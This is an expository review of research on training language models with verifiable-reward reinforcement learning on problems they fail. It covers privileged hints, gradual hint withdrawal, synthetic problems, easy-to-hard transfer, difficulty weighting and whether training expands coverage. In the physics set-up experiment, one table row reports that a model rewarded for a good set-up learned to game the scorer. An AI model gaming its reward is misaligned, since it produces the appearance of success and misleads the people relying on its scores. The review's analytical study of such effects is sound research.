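Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied competition mathematics, where there are no smaller versions of a problem to practise on and no partial tests. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), shows the model the beginning of a human-written solution during training. This information is "privileged" because the model does not have it when it is tested.

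They first tried to make the model explore more by itself, and none of these attempts solved more of the hard problems than ordinary GRPO:

- **Rewarding unpredictable word choices.** The model's output became steadily more random early in training and never recovered.
- **Loosening GRPO's clip,** so that a rare success could change the model more. This also made the output more random.
- **Rewarding pass@k instead of pass@1.** Results got worse as k increased. If a problem's pass rate is zero, its pass@k is zero too, so the new reward gives no signal either. When a success does occur, this reward gives some of the credit to the failed rollouts, and the model learns less from the success.

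Mixing in easy problems didn't help either. In a small experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, the model learned the hard problem slightly faster when the easy one was closely related and much more slowly when it was unrelated. Qu, Setlur and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model where it already earns rewards.

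POPE prepares each hard problem as follows:

1. Cut the human solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the untrained model reaches the right answer at least once. If no opening works, use a random one that is shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Add the opening to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from there.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of hard problems with and without their openings.

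For the equation x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379², the prompt might include an opening that reveals only that the left side is a perfect square. The model would have to finish the solution, and the verifier would grade its final answer as usual. GRPO doesn't train the model to write the opening, because the opening is part of the prompt.

Each opening stays the same length throughout training rather than being phased out, and the unguided half of the training set lets the model apply what it has learned. According to Qu, Setlur and colleagues, the learning transfers because the openings teach the model to finish a solution from partway through, so without one it only needs to reach a similar point by itself. Reasoning models also tend to go back over earlier steps, so guided rollouts give them practice with the opening as well.

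To test this explanation, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any part of the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening but had a lower pass@32 without it.

The table gives the main results in percent. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is usually harder than the AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
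|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Hard problems only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| The same with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 | 70.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 48.1 |

The untrained model succeeds on 0.57% of further attempts at problems it had failed 128 times in a row. If its pass rate on a problem were exactly 0.57%, it would have a 48% chance of failing 128 times in a row. The model could therefore solve many of these problems, though very rarely, which explains how ordinary GRPO on the hard problems alone could reach 13.6%.

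Compared with that run, POPE added only 2 points to pass@1 on the hard problems but nearly 10 to pass@16, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least occasionally. The model trained on these problems, however, and may have memorised some of the answers, so the two competitions are a better test. When the training set had no easy problems, POPE led by 3.5 points on the AIME, about one problem in 30, and by 6.8 on HMMT. When it included 1,000 easy problems, the lead disappeared on the AIME but remained on HMMT, at 3.4 points for pass@1 and 10.3 for pass@16.

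POPE also worked much better than training the model to imitate the human solutions, which lowered the model's scores on both competitions. Qu, Setlur and colleagues think that human solutions use a different style of reasoning from the model's and that copying them disrupts the model's reasoning.

### Taking the help away

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) argues that POPE and similar methods improve the model on the wrong prompt, because the model will never be given an opening in use. It corrects for this by multiplying each guided rollout's weight by how likely the model was to write it without the opening, divided by how likely it was with the opening.

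Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time without help and 50% of the time with it. On average, the correction multiplies the weight of a success by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the weight of a failure by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. A solution that copies the help gets almost no credit, while one the model could have written without it keeps most of its credit.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrected method scored 3.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average across mathematics benchmarks. With models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, guided training without the correction did worse than ordinary GRPO, but the corrected version still did better. So POPE's results with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model may not carry over to weaker models.

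In theory, the correction makes the average update the same as unguided training would give with unlimited rollouts. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, that update is small. Guidance makes the signal easier to detect in a group of eight rollouts, but not stronger.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave the model help on such problems and gradually withdrew it. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 problems in a set of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO on the full set, it still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of those 147. The much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote step-by-step solutions. When the untrained model saw the first quarter of the steps, its pass@8 on these problems rose from 2.2% to 34.0%, and with all the steps it reached 85.4%.

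The training set was the 128 problems with the shortest texts among those DeepSeek could solve. Each problem had a limit on how many solution steps the model could see, which started at the full solution. Each time a problem came up, the method showed the model a random number of steps, from zero to the limit. If at least half the rollouts succeeded, the limit fell to that number, and it never went back up. A problem with a nine-step solution therefore starts with a one-in-ten chance of appearing without help. Once the limit falls to three, the chance is one in four, and once it falls to zero, the problem always appears without help.

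| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks | Pass@256 on 90 AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| GRPO on all 2,000 problems | 44.3% | 60.0% |
| Gradual withdrawal on 128 unsolved problems | 47.3% | 70.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same 128 solutions reached an average of only 39.8%. But no run trained on 128 problems that the model could already solve, and a single easy problem can produce more than half of the gain from a full training set. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that unsolved problems taught the model more than easier ones would have. The coverage gain, nine more AIME problems solved at pass@256 than with ordinary GRPO, is harder to explain as something easier problems would also have produced.

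### Hints and new problems

A model can also write its own hints for problems it fails to solve. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question with its correct answer, had it explain why the answer was right, and then had it condense the explanation into a hint that named the key idea. During training, the model received the hint only after every rollout for a problem had failed. It then tried again with the hint in all but one rollout, so that the new group was less likely to be all correct.

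The method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average for three models when the models used their own hints, and by 1.4 to 3.4 points when the hints came from a stronger model. The more a hint revealed, the worse the trained model did. When the prompt contained the answer, the model learned to copy it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also report gains in coverage. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a pass@1024 of 67.2% before training, 63.4% after GRPO, 69.7% after training with its own hints and 95.2% after training with a stronger model's hints. But GPQA questions are multiple choice, and a model that guessed at random would almost certainly score 100% in 1,024 attempts, so part of the increase may come from the model guessing more widely.

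Another option is to write new problems based on the unsolved ones. *MagicBeanStalk* tested this on 98 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts. For each, a stronger model wrote an easier problem that needed some of the same reasoning steps. With the easier problem and its worked solution in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b's average accuracy on the original problems rose from 0% to 46.9%, and it solved 78 of the 98 at least once.

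To build training problems, a strong model breaks each unsolved problem into a tree of simpler ones, writes new and harder versions of the simplest, and combines these step by step into a new problem with the same structure as the original. The team keeps a new problem if the model being trained solves it in one to seven of eight attempts and finishes at least one correct answer within the token limit. This method produced at least one usable new problem for about 75% of the unsolved problems, compared with 44% when the strong model only wrote variations.

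Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. A plain difficulty filter, which trained the model only on existing problems it sometimes solved, reached 67.0%, or 2.8 points less. Answers in these tests were limited to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000, the model scored 75.9% before this training and 77.4% after training on the new problems, so much of the gain at the lower limit came from reaching an answer in fewer tokens.

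The model had failed about 1,250 of the original problems in all eight attempts. Before training, it solved 9.5% of these at least once in eight new attempts, which is the improvement to expect from regression to the mean alone. It solved 25.0% after training on the new problems and 23.2% after training on the simple variations, so the more elaborate method helped only slightly more on these hard problems.

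### Supplying physics knowledge

The least encouraging evidence comes from a controlled experiment in Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys*, which trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics problems. These included 160 hard problems, of which the untrained model solved at most 16 in eight attempts each. The training supplied each problem's set-up, meaning the choice of physical principles and relevant quantities made before any algebra. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on 87 hard held-out problems from 16% to 26%, and the table uses this result as the baseline for comparison.

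| How the training supplied the set-up | Effect during training | Held-out accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt | Correct statements about the set-up rose from 55% to 92% | +1 point (95% interval −1 to +3) |
| Derivation by a stronger model | Success on the problems it touched rose from 12% to 59% | −5 points (−8 to −3) |
| Set-up that the model writes out first | Correct set-ups rose from 29% to 45% | −3 points (−5 to −1) |
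| Fine-tuning to ask questions about the set-up | 99% of answers opened with questions | No better than the untrained model |
| Reward for a good set-up | The model learned to game the scorer | Not measurable |

Giving the model the full derivation raised its score on the training problems from 12% to 59%, but the model did worse on new problems than one that had received no help. A study that tested only the training problems would have missed the second result.

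The experiment was small, with one run of at most 60 updates for each kind of help, and the model saw each problem about twice. Zhu and Han's run lasted 1,200 steps on 128 problems, so the model saw each one about 1,200 times. More practice may be necessary for the help to carry over, but it was not enough in one further test. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve it on the other 293 hard problems or on the held-out ones.

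## What training on easier problems does for harder ones

A team can also train only on easier problems and hope that the gains carry over to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions with their answers, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. The models usually got 70% to 100% of the gain that training on hard questions would have given them. According to Kordi, Nayak and colleagues' *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a model fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily do better on harder ones, but a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them, could. Kordi and colleagues repeated the test with ten levels of difficulty instead of two or three,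 and found that transfer was strongest between neighbouring levels and weakened as the gap grew.

### Transferring, and transferring as well as hard data

The 70% to 100% range is for a ratio that Hase and colleagues call the Supervision Gap Recovered. Suppose a model answers 30% of hard questions correctly with no training, 38% after training on easy questions and 40% after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions recovers 8 of the 10 points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

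In this example, the model reaches 30% with no training, 38% with easy training and 40% with hard training, so easy data helps on hard problems, but less than hard data does. A study that compares easy training only with no training can't show whether easy data works as well as hard data. The ratio is also unreliable when hard training adds little. If hard training reached 31% and easy training 32%, the ratio would be 200%, even though the scores differ by only one point.

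Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. In practice, easy data can work better than hard data, because hard questions cost more to label and their answer keys contain more mistakes.

Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in six public benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 models. These estimates correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, so the easy and hard sets in earlier work may have overlapped more than their labels indicated. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest tenth of one benchmark, it improved on the nearby tenths but did badly from about the sixth tenth upwards. When the gap between training and test difficulty was large enough, accuracy fell below its level before this training. Training on the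 hardest tenth of another benchmark made the model worse at easy questions.

Those results mostly concern the weaker claim, since Kordi and colleagues did not test a model on the tenth it had trained on. The training sets were also small (about 130 questions for GSM8K), which may have limited transfer. Both teams trained models on supplied answers, whereas in RLVR a model learns from its own attempts.

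### How other problems move a hard one

In Decugis and colleagues' runs on software bugs, the model improved about as much on unseen problems as on the 4,522 it trained on. The unseen problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Training problems that the model first saw partway through the run also had about the same pass rates as those it had already trained on. However, the average pass rate started at 0.44 on both SWE-bench Verified and the training set, so the comparison shows that learning carries over to new problems, but not that it carries over from easy problems to hard ones.

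To find out which problems gained, Decugis and colleagues tracked the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), and described training by a simple rule:

log-odds after = shift + stretch × log-odds before

There is also a noise term, because problems don't all gain the same amount. The shift raises every problem equally. A stretch of 1 means the odds of success rise by the same factor on every problem, and a stretch above 1 means easy problems gain more. The software run with Dr. GRPO had a stretch of 1.23. The table shows the effect of that stretch, assuming a shift of 1.3.

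| Pass rate before | After, with a stretch of 1 | After, with a stretch of 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 8.9% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.54% |

With the larger stretch, performance on the hardest problem barely improves, even though the shift applies to it too. In the actual run, the model still failed every rollout in about a quarter of groups, and that share stopped falling after about 200 steps.

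Decugis and colleagues attribute the stretch to the weight Dr. GRPO gives each problem, p(1−p), where p is the pass rate. This weight is largest at a pass rate of one half. Most of their training problems had pass rates below that, so the easier ones were closer to the maximum weight and the model learned them faster. Using only this weight and the current pass rates, they predicted a stretch of 1.19, close to the measured 1.23.

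The prediction assumes that the model's success on a problem changes only through training on that problem's own rollouts, but the same runs suggest that the model improves on a problem mostly by training on others. The prediction can still hold if training on a problem mainly helps with others of similar difficulty, as Kordi and colleagues found in supervised training. But no run trained on easy problems alone, which would have tested this directly.

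### Weighting training towards harder problems

If the weight decides which problems gain, changing it should help the hard ones. Decugis and colleagues compared several weighting rules. Their power rule multiplies Dr. GRPO's weight by a power of the failure rate, which moves the peak to a lower pass rate. MaxRL, developed by other researchers, divides the weight by the pass rate. The table gives each rule's push as a share of its push at p = 0.5, assuming unlimited rollouts.

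| Rule | Push | p = 0.05 | p = 0.125 | p = 0.33 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p(1−p) | 19% | 44% | 89% | 36% |
| Power rule | p(1−p)² | 36% | 77% | 119% | 7% |
| MaxRL | 1−p | 190% | 175% | 133% | 20% |

On SWE-bench Verified, each tenfold increase in attempts cut the starting model's share of unsolved problems by about 59%. After training, the reduction was 54% with Dr. GRPO, 59% with the power rule and 57% with MaxRL. The models trained with the power rule and MaxRL therefore solved more of the hard problems than the Dr. GRPO model when they had many attempts.

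Decugis and colleagues built Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy (FADE) to limit the noise from focusing on very hard problems. FADE moves the peak of the power rule to the model's current average pass rate. When that average reaches 0.5, the weight is the same as Dr. GRPO's. They reason that problems still unsolved late in training are probably faulty or out of reach. FADE also gives failures extra weight when the model's word choices become too predictable.

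They tested Qwen2.5-7B, after supervised fine-tuning, on 454 recent competitive programming problems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Pass@8 rule | 33.8 | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| Power rule | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

The pass@8 rule concentrates on problems where only one of the eight rollouts succeeded. It scored below Dr. GRPO, but that may be because it also ignores failures.

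Focusing more on harder problems helped less consistently elsewhere. On the same test, a 32-billion-parameter model's pass@100 was 82.9 with the power rule, 83.7 with Dr. GRPO and 85.3 with FADE. On a larger set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model leveled off after 50,000 steps with the power rule, 30,000 with FADE and 20,000 with Dr. GRPO.

All of these models were trained on code, and the gains on hard code problems did not reliably carry over to mathematics. On both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@100 was about one problem lower with the power rule than with Dr. GRPO. The larger model's single-attempt accuracy was 17 to 19 points lower.

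### Whether reinforcement learning transfers because it skips the extremes

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO transfers better than supervised fine-tuning because GRPO learns only from problems the model sometimes solves, while supervised fine-tuning learns from every example.

They tested the idea on models that process images as well as text. A model answered each training question eight times, and they labelled the question easy if every answer was right, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to name objects in photographs.

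| Training questions | Photographs like the training set | Artistic pictures of the same objects | Photographs that mislead classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 | −6.2 |

Training on hard examples helped the model with familiar photographs as much as training on medium ones did, but it greatly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Even with 5% hard examples in the training set, the model scored 3.7 points lower on the artistic pictures than with none. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produce larger gradients, so a few of them can dominate training.

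Averaged over four tests on unfamiliar data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher after supervised training on filtered examples than after GRPO on the full set. It scored 57.6% after supervised training on the full set, 59.5% after GRPO, 60.4% after supervised training on medium examples, and 61.1% after supervised training on easy and medium examples.

The results fit their explanation, but they come mostly from supervised runs. Supervised training on a hard example pushes the model towards an answer it never gave, while GRPO can only reinforce answers the model produced itself, so the damage from hard examples may be weak evidence about hard problems in RLVR. Easy examples also helped, although GRPO learns nothing from them, so leaving out hard examples seems to matter more than focusing on medium ones. Training on easy and medium problems together also gave better results than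 training on the full set in RLVR, for two small mathematics models.

Unfamiliar pictures aren't necessarily harder problems. The closest test of reasoning used 6,400 school mathematics and science problems with solutions written by a larger model. After supervised training on the medium problems, the model averaged 55.3% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 53.9% after supervised training on all the problems and 53.1% after GRPO. This is evidence that filtering helps slightly, but it doesn't show how well easy problems prepare a model for hard ones.

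### Long problems and crowded problems

A problem can be hard because it takes many steps or because it contains a lot of irrelevant detail. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied these two factors separately in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*. They trained a small model (107 million parameters) from scratch on artificial stories in which people give, lend, sell and break objects, so they knew exactly what was in its training data.

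Depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in question. Complexity, from 1 to 6, sets how many other people and objects the story contains and how much their histories intertwine. Pretraining covered depths 1 to 4 at complexities 1 and 2. Zhu and colleagues then used GRPO to train copies of the pretrained model on 15 selections from the 60 combinations of depth and complexity, each with 220,000 problems. A problem counted as solved only if the steps were right as well as the answer, which rules out most lucky guesses.

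The model learned four kinds of task:

- **Deductive:** follow the events and work out who has the object.
- **Abductive:** work backwards to find a missing event or starting fact.
- **Inductive:** work out a family relationship from examples.
- **Analogy:** apply the relationship between two people to another pair.

One training selection contained shallow problems of varying complexity, another contained simple problems of varying depth, and a third combined the two but contained no problem that was both deep and complex. Training on the combined selection gave a pass@128 7.6 points higher than the complexity-only selection and 7.9 points higher than the depth-only selection. On deductive problems the lead was about 12 points and held across nearly every combination of depth and complexity, so the model seems to have combined two kinds of difficulty that it had practised separately. On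 abductive problems the three selections were about level, and on analogy problems the combined selection was 5 points behind each of the others.

For deductive, inductive and analogy problems, coverage across all 15 selections rose about 50% to 70% as much on combinations outside the training set as on those inside it. This ratio is only a rough parallel to the Supervision Gap Recovered, because the combinations outside the training set were sometimes easier than those inside it, not harder.

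Abductive problems were an exception, because no training selection reliably improved coverage on the combinations it left out. Training on only the easiest block lowered coverage by 0.7 points, and training on only the deepest simple problems lowered it by 4.8. The largest loss, 17.9 points, came from training on everything except the easiest block and testing on that block. This resembles the forgetting that Nguyen and colleagues saw in long runs on hard problems. Zhu and colleagues suggest that working backwards needs direct practice because the model has to reconstruct several missing states and choose between competing explanations.

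Training in three stages from easy to hard gave a lower pass@1 than mixing all the levels, by 3.7 points when the stages followed complexity and 6.1 points when they followed depth. Training from hard to easy lowered it by 2.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. The total number of problems was the same, so the model got less practice in each stage, and later stages could overwrite what it had learned in earlier ones.

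Zhu and colleagues trained each selection only once, and their statistical tests account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. They also rewarded correct steps, which most RLVR runs do not. When they rewarded only the final answer, abductive accuracy fell below its level before reinforcement learning.

### Easy and mixed problems in small training sets

Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, compared training on easy problems with training on mixed ones when only 100 to 500 problems are available. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three kinds of generated problem: counting the numbers that meet a series of conditions, answering questions about graphs, and tracking objects that move and turn on a grid.

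Ten other models attempted every problem once. A problem counted as easy if at least two thirds of them solved it. The mixed sets and the tests each contained roughly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task and training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
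| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Bauer and colleagues claim that mixed data can be five times as efficient because, on counting, training on 100 mixed problems gave the same accuracy as training on 500 easy ones. But they ran each setting once and tested on only 200 problems, so the 4.2-point difference between training on 200 and 500 easy problems could easily be chance. The run on 100 easy problems became unstable partway through, and training on 500 mixed problems gave lower accuracy than training on 100. All the counting runs had the same number of steps, so the model practised each problem less often when the set was larger.

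The spatial results are the best evidence that easy problems can nearly replace a mixture. Training on easy sets produced 78%, 109% and 91% of the gain from mixed sets at the three sizes, measured on the whole test, including its easy third. On counting, models trained on easy problems improved mainly on easy questions and did poorly on harder ones. No run used only hard problems, so the experiment can't compare the gains from easy and hard training sets.

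On graphs, easy training did better at every training-set size, though by only 0.2 points with 200 problems. The mixed sets had larger graphs, averaging 14.9 nodes against 12.6, which needed longer answers, but answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The verifier could not extract an answer from 67% to 73% of responses in mixed training, against 59% to 65% in easy training, and the reward included a penalty for reaching the limit. Mixed training may have done worse because the model couldn't finish its answers, not because hard graph problems are less useful for training. Repeating the runs with a higher limit would separate the two explanations.

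## Twenty trained models compared with the models they started from

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR, with or without a difficulty filter, can teach a model reasoning that the starting model lacked. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues concluded that it had not done so in any model they tested. A month later, Nvidia researchers reported that ProRL, their recipe for much longer training, expanded the set of problems a small model could solve. In October 2026, Shan Yang compared twenty released models with their starting points in *What Outcome RL Buys*, and split each accuracy gain into parts to see how much came from newly solved problems.

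### Coverage before and after training

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
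| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on the competition problems nearly tripled, but coverage fell by five points. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the coverage loss came later.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, another trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its starting model solved the same 19 and four more. On about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model missed, and missed four that the starting model solved. Training a 7B model on a stronger model's solutions did increase the number of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues think RLVR rarely does this because the model learns only from answers it already tends to write.

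The second version of ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a total of 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. Sun and colleagues report that in the ProRL results, coverage grew on tasks where the starting model did badly, specifically puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared both versions of ProRL with the starting model question by question. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. Each model got 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. The table shows the results for the second version.

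| Questions | Solved by both | Only by ProRL | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

The 175 questions lost against 48 gained are a real decline, since chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers had claimed, but so were most of the losses. Results varied by puzzle. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, the first version of ProRL still scored higher than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28% against the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024.

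### Lucky guesses and unfamiliar tasks

In mathematics, lucky guesses can inflate coverage at thousands of attempts. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would have a 99.97% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 8,192 tries. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems at that many attempts and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%. The starting model's three-problem lead could come partly from more varied guesses. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models gave less varied final answers than their starting models, which would make lucky guesses rarer.

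*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that guessing can't inflate. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. With τ at 1%, the random guesser scores zero on the AIME, though its pass@1024 is 64%. Guessing doesn't fully explain the decline, however, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

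Other teams have found clear gains in coverage, mostly on unfamiliar tasks. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved mazes with at least five steps and two turns, even in 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved two-turn mazes about 10% of the time. The gain was larger on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, which went from no successes to essentially complete coverage. Even in mathematics, *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reports that a model trained with ordinary RLVR stayed ahead of its starting model on the AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024, though the starting model overtook it on MATH500. These results fit Nguyen and colleagues' explanation that forgetting outweighs new learning where a model was already strong.

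A fall in total coverage can therefore hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that most training steps cannot raise coverage at all. A problem solved once in eight rollouts has an estimated pass rate of 12.5%, which gives it a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on it can improve only the model's reliability, and may make its answers less varied. In a run on MATH, training from the fifth epoch to the twentieth raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

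The same researchers then applied a difficulty filter at every step, updating the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. Their rewards are +1 and −1, like the fixed scale that Nie and colleagues tried, so a problem whose rollouts all fail can still change the model. Part of the gain may come from the model spreading its answers more widely.

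### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most of the dispute is about results over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Yang instead studied the gain in single-attempt accuracy, which developers usually report, and how the token limit affects it. Tests normally count an unfinished answer as wrong, so a trained model can score higher by reasoning better or by reaching an answer sooner.

Yang splits the gain into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering within the limit more often. Reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model does answer. Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

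Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the starting model left 10 of them unsolved.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Other 90 problems: answers finished | 70% | 90% |
| Other 90 problems: finished answers that are right | 60% | 70% |
| Other 90 problems: accuracy | 42% | 63% |
| The 10 unsolved problems: accuracy | 0% | 10% |
| All 100 problems: accuracy | 37.8% | 57.7% |

The total gain is 19.9 points, which divides as follows:

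1. **Finishing.** The trained model finishes 20 points more of its answers and gets 70% of them right, which is worth 14 points on the 90 problems, or 12.6 on all 100.
2. **Reliability.** The starting model finished 70% of its answers, and the trained model is right 10 points more often, which is worth 7 points on the 90, or 6.3 on all 100.
3. **Reach.** An accuracy of 10% on the 10 unsolved problems is worth 1 point. But the trained model will also have failed some problems eight times that the starting model can sometimes solve. If the starting model scores 5% on 10 such problems, that is worth 0.5 points. To correct for regression to the mean, Yang subtracts this from reach, leaving 0.5, and adds it to reliability, which becomes 6.8.

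The order of the calculation slightly changes the size of each part. Here, the 1.8 points that come from improving in both ways at once count as finishing. Yang reports that counting them as reliability instead rarely changes which part is larger.

### Results for the twenty models

The twenty models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all but two have 7 billion or fewer. Yang tested each one and its starting model on 300 physics problems, MATH500, 276 recent competition mathematics problems and 671 mostly harder physics problems. The first table gives the average gain in points on the 300 physics problems, at the token limit each developer used in training.

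| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose starting models often ran out of tokens | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| The other sixteen | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| All twenty | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Reach averaged 0.3 points and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four tests. For some models it was slightly negative.

ProRL's second version gained 17.8 points, the most of any model on these problems. Its starting model finished 45% of its answers within 8,000 tokens, while ProRL finished 99%, so the whole gain came from finishing more answers rather than from greater reach. This does not contradict the puzzle results, since Yang did not test puzzles.

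A shorter answer can be a real improvement, but a longer limit often gives the starting model the same benefit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models got 68% right and the starting models 44%, but the starting models got 80% with 64,000 tokens. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a model making the same adjustment to a token limit during training. Under a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model first learned to compress its reasoning and got worse at solving problems, then recovered over one or two thousand steps. When the developers raised the limit to 16,000, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps.

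Some of the reliability gain also has little to do with reasoning. Yang sampled 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. On 12 of them, the right and wrong answers being compared differed only in their form or in how the checker graded them.

### The problems only the trained model solved

Yang also checked individual problems that a trained model had solved and its starting model had failed eight times. For 121 of these, all in physics, Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts:

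- The starting model solved 87 at least once.
- Another 22 no longer separated the two models when both answered again.
- On 9, the starting model's answers were wrong only in form.
- The remaining 3 held up as physics that the starting model got wrong every time.

Yang read another 23 such problems without the extra attempts, and 2 of those held up. That makes 5 of 144, or 3.5%.

The meaning of this percentage depends on what counts as new. If the starting model solves a problem once in 64 attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, the problem counts as old ability. Of the 87 problems that the starting model eventually solved, the trained model had solved 12 in at least four of eight attempts. For anyone who can make only a few attempts, that is a large improvement, although it is sharpening by definition.

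Yang also asked whether the trained models' solutions contained steps that the starting models never wrote. A language model compared right and wrong solutions and listed the steps that one had and the other lacked. In a random sample, Yang confirmed ten of the trained models' new steps, and nine of those appeared in other answers by the starting model. The sample was small, and only one person judged it.

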